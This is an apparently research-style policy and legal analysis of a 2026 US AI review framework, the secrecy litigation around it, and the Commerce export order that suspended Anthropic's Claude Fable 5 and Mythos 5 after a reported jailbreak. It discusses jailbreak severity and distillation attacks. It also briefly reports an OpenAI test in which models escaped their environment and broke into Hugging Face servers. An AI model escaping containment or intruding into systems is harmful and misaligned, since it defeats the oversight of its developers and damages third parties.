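Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy defends the exclusion in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and Hoefer argues that a voluntary arrangement was never suited to Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Those companies have little reason to seek the US government's approval. He thinks restrictions on using Chinese models belong in separate decisions about access and government purchasing.

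Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration seems more worried about a few companies dominating closed AI than about Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expects the exclusion to help Chinese companies because their open models avoid the review that American closed models face.

Hoefer is right that the framework could not have reached Chinese laboratories, but his argument does not explain why it excludes American developers of open models, who could volunteer for a review as easily as Anthropic or OpenAI. The administration has considered other measures against Chinese models, including adding their developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that face special license requirements.

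### The refusal to publish

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which outside observers had expected to read. The White House official who announced the framework's completion rejected the idea that unclassified material had to be public, saying officials were not going to "broadcast them to everyone".

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. It sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The defendants are the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the one headed by the National Cyber Director.

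In mid-September, the government produced the first documents, 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they revealed little except that Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for the arrangement. It also asked for the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July under another part of the order.

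On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four defendants. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. It described none of the records as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | July 31, 2026 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal communications |
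| Draft of the executive order | 7 | May 24, 2026 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The dates show that officials were clearing trusted partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The office said the partners' names come from confidential customer lists submitted to it. This suggests that developers propose customers and the government decides which of them can have early access to the model. The list does not show how many models the messages were about or whether officials refused anyone.

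Some of the grounds are more convincing than others. Companies have an interest in keeping customer lists private, and the government can usually protect legal advice on a draft. The national security claim over the framework is less convincing, because that exemption applies only to properly classified records and a White House official called the framework unclassified in August. The claim may still succeed, since an agency can classify a document after someone requests it, but a court could reasonably ask why the framework's status changed.

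The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is also a poor fit, because it protects information that companies share about cyber threats, whereas the framework is a set of rules that officials wrote.

The refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. The framework was unpublished when CBS News reported on it on September 10 and remained so at the start of December. A letter from senators had not changed the administration's position.

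### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 President Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to the Associated Press report published by Fortune as *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will coordinate federal efforts to keep the country ahead in AI and consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. It was not given a review role.

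The members named that day included the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The NSA director and the National Cyber Director, who have central roles in the review, were not among them. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton could still influence reviews informally, since the NSA belongs to the intelligence community he leads, but the announcement did not transfer any section 3 powers to him or the task force.

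### How much needs to be secret?

There are strong reasons to classify the benchmark. A test of hacking ability has to include realistic tasks, and some may involve unpatched flaws. Publishing them could help attackers and show foreign governments what the NSA knows. Developers could also train a model on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and its score would then overstate its ability on other tasks. If they knew the threshold, they could tune a model to score just below it.

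Even Protect Democracy does not ask for the benchmark or the threshold. But classification prevents independent experts from checking whether the NSA's test measures real danger. Officials could partly address this by letting outside researchers with security clearances examine the test, and the order allows officials to share assessments with researchers.

These reasons do not apply to the procedure, because an attacker gains little from knowing who conducts a review, how long it lasts or how a company can contest the result. Protect Democracy argues that without such rules, Congress cannot oversee the program and courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify. A company that officials reject as a trusted partner cannot find out why, and the public cannot detect favoritism. The information also goes out of date quickly, because officials may apply the framework again each time a developer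 finishes a new model.

The complaint uses an accident at OpenAI to show the practical consequences. Outside researchers could study the failure in detail, but they could not find out whether the federal review tests for it. In July 2026, models in an internal test escaped their environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report by the end of August. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis, which traced how about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on a message board.

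The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which distrusts regulation, also criticized the framework as "hidden" and "black-boxed" because outsiders would not know its criteria, its trusted partners or even which companies it covered.

Allen goes further and writes that the administration set up the process without any legal authority. That is too strong if the arrangement is truly voluntary, since a president does not need a new statute to have agencies examine models that companies offer them. The administration does need legal authority if officials can stop a company from releasing a model. Outsiders cannot tell from the order alone whether the framework lets officials do that.

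The best argument for keeping some of the procedure secret is that a published list of partners would tell thieves which hospitals, banks or software companies hold a powerful model that nobody else has yet. It would also reveal each developer's customers to its competitors. These risks justify withholding the partners' names and the security arrangements at each site, but not the criteria for choosing partners, which officials could publish without identifying any of them. The government maintains that it cannot separate and release any part of the 60 pages, including any part of the seven-page framework.

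Josh Becker, a California state senator whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, supported the lawsuit in a sworn statement (Becker (2026), in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*). Protect Democracy told the court that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal framework. They could not check whether its confidentiality terms conflict with what state law requires developers to disclose.

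## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Both run on the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public, with safeguards to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it for defensive work.

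The government knew the launch was coming. Anthropic said that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups had worked with it for thousands of hours in total to test Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told officials about the release several times and that they had not objected.

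### From launch to shutdown

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak" of Fable 5, a way past its safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy had mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Bessent. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every laboratory's frontier models. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) gives a different account, from a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

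Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, discussed the model with other officials on Friday morning. The NSA looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof". Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than one that removed all the safeguards. Cai and Haslett report that he asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

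Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an is-informed letter that required Anthropic to get a license before exporting, reexporting or transferring Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

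Press accounts differ on how fully Lutnick explained the order. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in Dawn, 2026) says he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, in News Times, 2026) says he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both can be right if he named the risk without giving evidence for it, which also fits Anthropic's complaint that it received no specific details. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

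### Why a ban on foreign nationals shut out everyone

Lutnick's order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans and anyone else who was not a foreign person, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

The order also covered foreign persons inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. A U.S. internet address does not show the user's citizenship, and a U.S. business customer might have foreign employees whom Anthropic had never dealt with directly. Any mistake could have brought criminal penalties, so Anthropic suspended both models for all users and left its other models running.

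Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the administration must have known that a total shutdown was Anthropic's only option (Breaking Defense, *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon*, 2026). The shutdown gave officials what they had wanted that afternoon, when they asked Anthropic to withdraw the models completely.

### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, who still advised the president, published the administration's account on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that he said the government issued the order "reluctantly". Other officials, and people close to both sides, spoke anonymously to Axios for *They screwed us* (2026).

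| Point in dispute | Administration officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The bypass opened a way from a consumer product to a cyberweapon | The bypass was narrow and revealed minor flaws that other public models could find |
| Response | Amodei refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| Warning | Officials spent hours trying to persuade the company | The company had 90 minutes and no details of the threat |
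| Launch | Anthropic knew a bypass was possible and released the model anyway | The government had explicitly approved the release |

Anthropic judges a bypass by what it unlocks. A universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful behavior, and nobody had found one for Fable 5. The company's safeguards also block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. Anthropic said the Amazon finding unlocked only routine defensive work within this margin.

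Anthropic's later tests support that description. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, agreed that both the original and later safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

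On the public evidence, Anthropic's description of the bypass is the more convincing one, though outsiders cannot assess the NSA's "proof". Officials could reply that although weaker models matched Amazon's results, a skilled attacker might have used the same bypass to get more from a stronger model. On a Friday afternoon, with the model open to the public, they could not rule out something worse. That was a reason for a short pause while experts investigated, but it does not show that the bypass was serious.

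The two sides agree more about what happened during the calls, and neither claims that Amodei agreed to take Fable 5 down. He could have paused access for a few days, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the order. Fixing the fault that afternoon was much less realistic. Anthropic later trained a new safeguard against the technique, but did not announce the result until June 30. With 90 minutes to act, its only realistic options were to withdraw the models or wait for the government to force it to.

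Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the new executive order. This criticism is weak because the order's review was voluntary and agencies had until August 1 to set it up.

### Suspicions about foreign partners

An earlier dispute over whom Anthropic allowed to use Mythos 5 is a better explanation than the bypass for why Lutnick's order covered that model. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic controlled the risk mainly by choosing who could use it.

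Several weeks before the order, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, that would receive access to Mythos, and officials approved it. The company later told them it had added about 50 more. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, relaying a *Washington Post* report, says that Anthropic took several days to name the additions and that the administration began reviewing export controls in the meantime.

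One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. The White House said officials had threatened export controls over that case. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

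*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) likewise reports that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when it discussed the bypass. If the suspicion was a main reason for the order, officials kept it from the company best placed to investigate.

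Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that CAISI handled such assessments. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS does not need their approval to send an is-informed letter.

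Jassy's call therefore probably triggered a step that some officials were already considering. The letter's reference to foreign military intelligence also fits their concern about who had access to Mythos better than it fits a fault in a consumer product.

### How the restrictions ended

Senior Anthropic technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce Department officials and Cairncross the next day. According to press accounts, the government wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible for any current model. By Tuesday the talks had deadlocked, but within two days Politico reported work on a deal.

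Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. In a letter seen by Axios (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), he said that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. The exemption also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

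The Commerce Secretary withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access from July 1. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He was describing the return of a model that the public had already been using as an approval, although Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 creates no power to require approval before a release.

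Foreign partners waited longer to regain access to Mythos 5. Even after the license requirement ended, Anthropic first restored the model to a set of US organizations and continued to coordinate with the government on expanding access to others in the US and abroad.

### What Anthropic agreed to

In his June 26 letter, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he did not explain what this meant. Anthropic gave more detail in its June 30 announcement, although it presented the measures as a mix of existing cooperation and new proposals.

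The most immediate change was to Fable 5 itself. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

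Anthropic made four broader commitments:

- **Testing before release:** When a model materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, designated government partners will get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards.
- **Sharing information:** The company will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test new safeguards, and join the federal clearinghouse for software flaws.
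- **Joint research:** It will assign staff and a significant amount of computing power to shared projects with the government.
- **A common standard:** It will work with officials and competitors on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for frontier developers.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed rating each jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily someone could find it. If officials and Anthropic had shared such a scale on June 12, they could at least have argued about the same criteria. Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first criterion.

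The commitment to testing before release closely resembles what Executive Order 14409 asks developers to do voluntarily. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they do not follow the order's process. After June, developers could still decline, but they knew they might face an order like the one against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

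### Was the order retaliation?

Anthropic and the administration had been fighting since early 2026. The Defense Department wanted a contract that allowed it to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When negotiations failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department also designated the company a supply chain risk, a label no American business had received before, and Anthropic sued.

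That night, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this easier to believe by boasting on X that his department had kicked Anthropic out three months earlier and that "every passing day" proved it right. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that even if the security concern was legitimate, the order "smacks of an ongoing vendetta".

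In August a federal court in California held that the Pentagon's designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investment guide. In September a federal appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's designations. Neither decision was about the Commerce Department's order. The August ruling makes retaliation by another part of the administration more plausible, but it does not establish Lutnick's motive.

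There is also good evidence that the order was not retaliation. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had a strong financial interest in Fable 5's success. Relations between Anthropic and the government had been improving before the order, partly because the government found Mythos useful. The NSA was reportedly using a preview version in offensive operations, and Bullock said that other parts of the government were "quietly walking back" the Pentagon's position. Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days. The administration also asked OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud, to limit GPT-5.6 the same month.

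Sacks and an unnamed White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Their denials prove little, but the sequence of events supports them. Officials had a specific complaint about partners, then received a report from a credible company, and asked for a voluntary withdrawal before using legal force.

The feud probably affected how quickly and severely officials acted. One official told Axios that colleagues who had argued for giving Anthropic another chance were now having doubts, and added, "They screwed us." A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the company might resolve the matter by changing its attitude. Officials who trusted Anthropic more might have given Amodei the weekend he needed to investigate. By September, they apparently did trust the company. Lutnick said it had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side", according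 to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

### Effects on security teams, customers and allies

Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks, and even the partners on Lutnick's list lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. This hurt security teams in particular, because the purpose of Project Glasswing was to find flaws before attackers do. Two days after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift it.

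On June 2, Anthropic expanded access through Project Glasswing to about 150 more institutions in 15 countries, according to SBS Star's *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls*. The South Korean members reportedly included Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and the state internet security agency. Ten days later, Anthropic needed a U.S. license to provide the new models to any of these foreign organizations.

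The order treated allies and adversaries alike. Anthropic already barred access to its products from China, so the new restriction mostly affected people in friendly countries and foreigners living in the United States. It also covered the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, unless they were American citizens or permanent residents. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, found it absurd to support selling advanced chips to China while barring Britain from the best American models.

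Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that the episode gave foreign customers a reason not to build their future on American AI. These customers have few domestic alternatives. The German broadcaster DW cites an estimate that Europe controls less than 5 percent of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. A European company worried about losing access overnight could keep a second supplier ready, but for now that supplier would probably be American or Chinese. At the G7 summit in France the following week, Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

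### Was it proportionate?

Officials described export controls as a "last resort" after a voluntary request had failed. The suspension was temporary and reversible, and it did not affect Anthropic's other models, whereas a successful attack on a bank or power grid might have done permanent damage. Anthropic had itself presented Mythos as too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus argued, in a post that Kahn quotes, that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it.

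William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, partly supports this view in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He considers unregulated access to advanced AI dangerous, thinks leaks matter more now that China is a capable competitor, and doubts that developers can ever produce a permanent technical fix. But he warns that strict controls push buyers toward other suppliers and encourage foreign competitors, as happened with night vision equipment and commercial satellites.

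There is a reasonable case for a brief suspension of Fable 5, but a much weaker one for the order Lutnick issued, which was far broader than the danger required. Officials had already approved 111 organizations to use Mythos, and on June 26 they showed that they could exempt a list of partners along with their foreign employees. They could have included such a list on June 12. They could also have exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff from the start, when the company needed its engineers to repair the fault.

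Shanahan expected openly available models to match these abilities within a few months. If he was right, a suspension was mainly useful for giving defenders time to find and patch flaws, but the order also deprived them of the strongest new tools for that work.

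## Whether giving access to a model counts as an export

The June 12 order required Anthropic to get a license before exporting Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Ordinary customers had only remote access, so they received answers but no copy of either model. If sending an answer is not an export, the provisions behind the order gave the Commerce Department no power to stop it, however dangerous the model was. No court has decided whether it is an export. The law gives good support for controlling the models' weights, some support for controlling dangerous answers, and very little for controlling every use of a running model.

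### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick cited a section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), and a section of the EAR, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), according to Mayer Brown.

Section 4817 has the President lead a regular process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, according to the official text in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how an export control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would slow its spread. They must also let the public comment, according to the version on FindLaw.

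The Commerce Secretary then sets controls on the technology the process has identified. According to the text LegalFix reproduces, the Secretary can start with temporary measures, which include telling a single company that it needs an export license, in what is known as an "is-informed" letter. This helps the government, because Congress approved these letters for new technologies without limiting them to particular countries. But the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out the process.

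On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public steps before treating the two models as an emerging technology. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked on what basis he could skip those steps. The order had not gone through interagency review, so the government would need to point to an earlier identification of the technology.

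The government could cite only one possible identification, BIS's November 2018 request for public comment on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence. But asking for comment on a field as broad as AI is very different from identifying a particular technology within it. The government could also argue that an interim control would be useless if officials had to finish the whole process first. The more natural reading, though, is that interim controls apply after the government identifies a technology and before it publishes a detailed rule.

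### Can a rule about military intelligence cover every foreigner?

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a license for "specific exports" without an identification process. BIS can do so where there is an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence organization from certain countries will get the item, or that someone will use it for a military-intelligence purpose in those countries. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and the countries under the tightest US restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea.

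The definitions are narrow. A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. A "military-intelligence end use" means developing, producing, operating or maintaining items on the US Munitions List, or certain other military items, in support of such an organization. Officials do not have to show such a use if they can show a risk that the organization will obtain the model.

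Lutnick's order covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. The government's best answer is that the list of countries describes where an item might end up, not where the exporter first sends it. BIS could require a license for a sale to a trader in Dubai because the trader might resell to the GRU. Likewise, a customer in any country could share an account with a Chinese officer.

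That argument justifies some controls outside the listed countries, but it relies on a strained reading of "specific exports". Just Security notes that earlier is-informed letters dealt with specific counterparties. The section also presumes that BIS will deny an application, which makes sense if the applicant wants to supply a company suspected of working for the GRU, but very little sense if the customer is a hospital in Toronto. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for finding a risk, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

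A court that deferred to officials on the level of risk might still accept the order's breadth. The larger problem is that both provisions apply only to exports, reexports and transfers, and neither redefines those terms. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export was the weights, the act of running the model or the capability itself. Rozenshtein's version is more useful in law because it separates the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any access to the running model.

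### A control on the weights

The EAR cover commodities, software and technology. They define technology as information "necessary" for the "development," "production" or "use" of an item, among other activities. The statute's general definition also uses "necessary." Many entries on the Commerce Control List apply a stricter test, covering only "required" information, which means information peculiarly responsible for an item's controlled performance. Mayer Brown writes that the EAR use "required" where the statute uses "necessary," but this describes those entries rather than the general definition.

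Model weights fit the general definition of technology fairly well, since nobody can run a model without them. The AI Diffusion Rule also classified them as technology. The definition lists "models" as a form of technology, though Mayer Brown points out that the word has been there since 1996 or earlier, long before models of this kind existed.

Rozenshtein calls a model's weights the "cleanest fit" for export control law. Sending them to a server in Canada would transmit an item out of the country. Letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco open the files would probably be a release, and therefore a deemed export.

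The engineer's case may depend on whether weights are object code, because BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* limits deemed exports to technology or source code "(but not object code)". If a court decided that weights were more like object code, Anthropic could share them with foreign staff inside the United States without a license, although it would still need one to send them abroad. The government has a good argument that weights are not object code, because they are data that a separate program reads to do its calculations, whereas object code is itself a program.

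A control on weights would affect only some of Anthropic's foreign employees. In 2011, BIS advised that a foreign national does not receive a deemed export of customers' data just by maintaining a cloud company's servers. Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* adds that access to other controlled software or technology could still require a license. By the same reasoning, the control would require a license for a foreign engineer who handles the weights but not for a foreign accountant.

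The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could rely on the exclusion for published software because so many people used the models. This argument is weak when applied to the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the exclusion as covering only software that people can freely pass on, and subscribers to Fable 5 never had a copy of the weights. Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners.

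The government would probably win a case about the weights, but a license requirement for them would have let Anthropic keep the models online. The company would only have had to prevent foreign staff from accessing the weight files.

### A control on dangerous answers

Suppose a customer in another country gets past the safeguards and asks Fable 5 to write a working attack on a company's router. The answer is information that leaves the United States, and the customer can read all of it. Whether sending that answer counts as an export doesn't depend on whether the customer has received the model.

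Rozenshtein thinks the definition of technology arguably covers answers of this kind, if they are necessary to develop or use something the EAR already control. The Commerce Control List includes technology for developing "intrusion software", software designed to defeat a computer's protections. But the entries for this technology exempt information that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The exemption would often cover answers to a security team that asks how to find and repair a flaw.

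Most answers, such as poems or contract summaries, would not be technology in the legal sense, so the EAR would not apply to them. The EAR also exclude published information, so an answer that repeated a publicly documented flaw would usually need no license. Anthropic said the flaws in the Amazon report were minor and already public.

The Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter, which required a license for the models themselves, did not identify any dangerous answers or the controlled items those answers would help someone build. An answer the model has not yet written is also only potential information, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

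To justify banning all foreign users because the model can give dangerous answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep those answers from them. The legal case therefore depends on the dispute over the Amazon bypass, where the public evidence favors Anthropic. A developer whose filters worked could comply with a control on dangerous answers by blocking them, without turning anyone away because of nationality.

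### A control on any use of the model

Lutnick's later letter shows that he treated access as an export. He wrote on June 26 that selected partners could now "access" Mythos 5 and that Anthropic no longer needed a license to "export" the model to them (quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

BIS had taken a different view of remote computing for years. In October 2008 a company asked whether the EAR covered cloud computing services, in which customers use a provider's computers over the internet. BIS (2009) answered that the EAR did not cover them, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality either.

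The customers in that opinion rented computing power to run programs of their own choosing. A closer comparison is a request to BIS about an online store whose customers, including some foreign government bodies, used controlled encryption software on the seller's servers without downloading it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that no software was exported, so there was no basis for requiring a license. A foreign customer sent data to a US server and got processed data back, which is roughly what happens when someone uses Fable 5.

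These opinions do not settle the matter. BIS limited the 2009 opinion to the facts it was given, and the EAR warn companies not to rely on advisory opinions as decisions that an item is subject to the rules. The facts also differ, because the cloud provider in the 2009 opinion could not see what its customers were running, whereas an AI developer supplies the model that produces the answer. In 2014 BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context". That statement supports controlling particular answers, but it does not make every answer an export of the model.

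BIS updated its definitions in a Federal Register rule (2016) that also covered technology stored and sent through the cloud. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained then that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. A release has to reveal the technology, and a person chatting with Fable 5 does not see the model's weights or design.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) finds the government's case persuasive. Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that the cautious course is to stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. This is a fair defense of acting quickly, but it assumes that using the model is a deemed export, which is the point in dispute.

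BIS's later rules also fit the older position better. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes a November 16, 2026 rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centers. The rule requires a license to ship chips when a party knows that the data center will supply large amounts of computing power to such companies. A rule published in the Federal Register in January had similarly made chip licenses depend on screening remote users. Both rules regulated the hardware without declaring remote use itself an export. Wiley concludes that the November rule narrows the old cloud exemption without entirely overturning it.

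### The distillation argument

The government's best argument for controlling all access is based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival's model picks up some of the original's abilities. Anthropic itself has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. Officials could argue that if enough answers let a competitor reproduce the model's abilities, selling those answers amounts to transferring the technology piece by piece.

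Officials may have had this in mind in June. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that they feared a China-linked group with access to Mythos would distill the model.

The Harvard Law Review responds by comparing access to a model with access to object code. The EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backward from it to something like the source code. The Review argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make access to a model an export. The comparison is less helpful for users abroad than for users in the United States, because sending object code out of the country is an export.

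A simpler objection, which applies everywhere, is that distillation takes a very large number of questions and produces a different model with different weights. One student asking for help with an essay has not received any meaningful part of Fable 5. The distillation argument might support a license for customers who buy answers in bulk, or a duty to watch for suspicious patterns of use. Congress has considered a milder response, a proposal to have NIST help companies counter distillation campaigns (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

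### Who would need a license

In this example, set in June 2026, an Indian engineer who works for Anthropic in San Francisco on a visa can open the model weights. A Canadian developer in Toronto uses Fable 5 to write software, a French student in Boston uses it for coursework, and a US citizen in Ohio uses it at a small business.

| Person | If the order controls weights | If it controls dangerous answers | If it controls any use |
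|---|---|---|---|
| Indian engineer in San Francisco | Anthropic needs a license | License only for answers containing controlled technology | Anthropic needs a license |
| Canadian developer in Toronto | No license | License only for answers containing controlled technology | Anthropic needs a license |
| French student in Boston | No license | License only for answers containing controlled technology | Anthropic needs a license |
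| US citizen in Ohio | No license | No license | No license |

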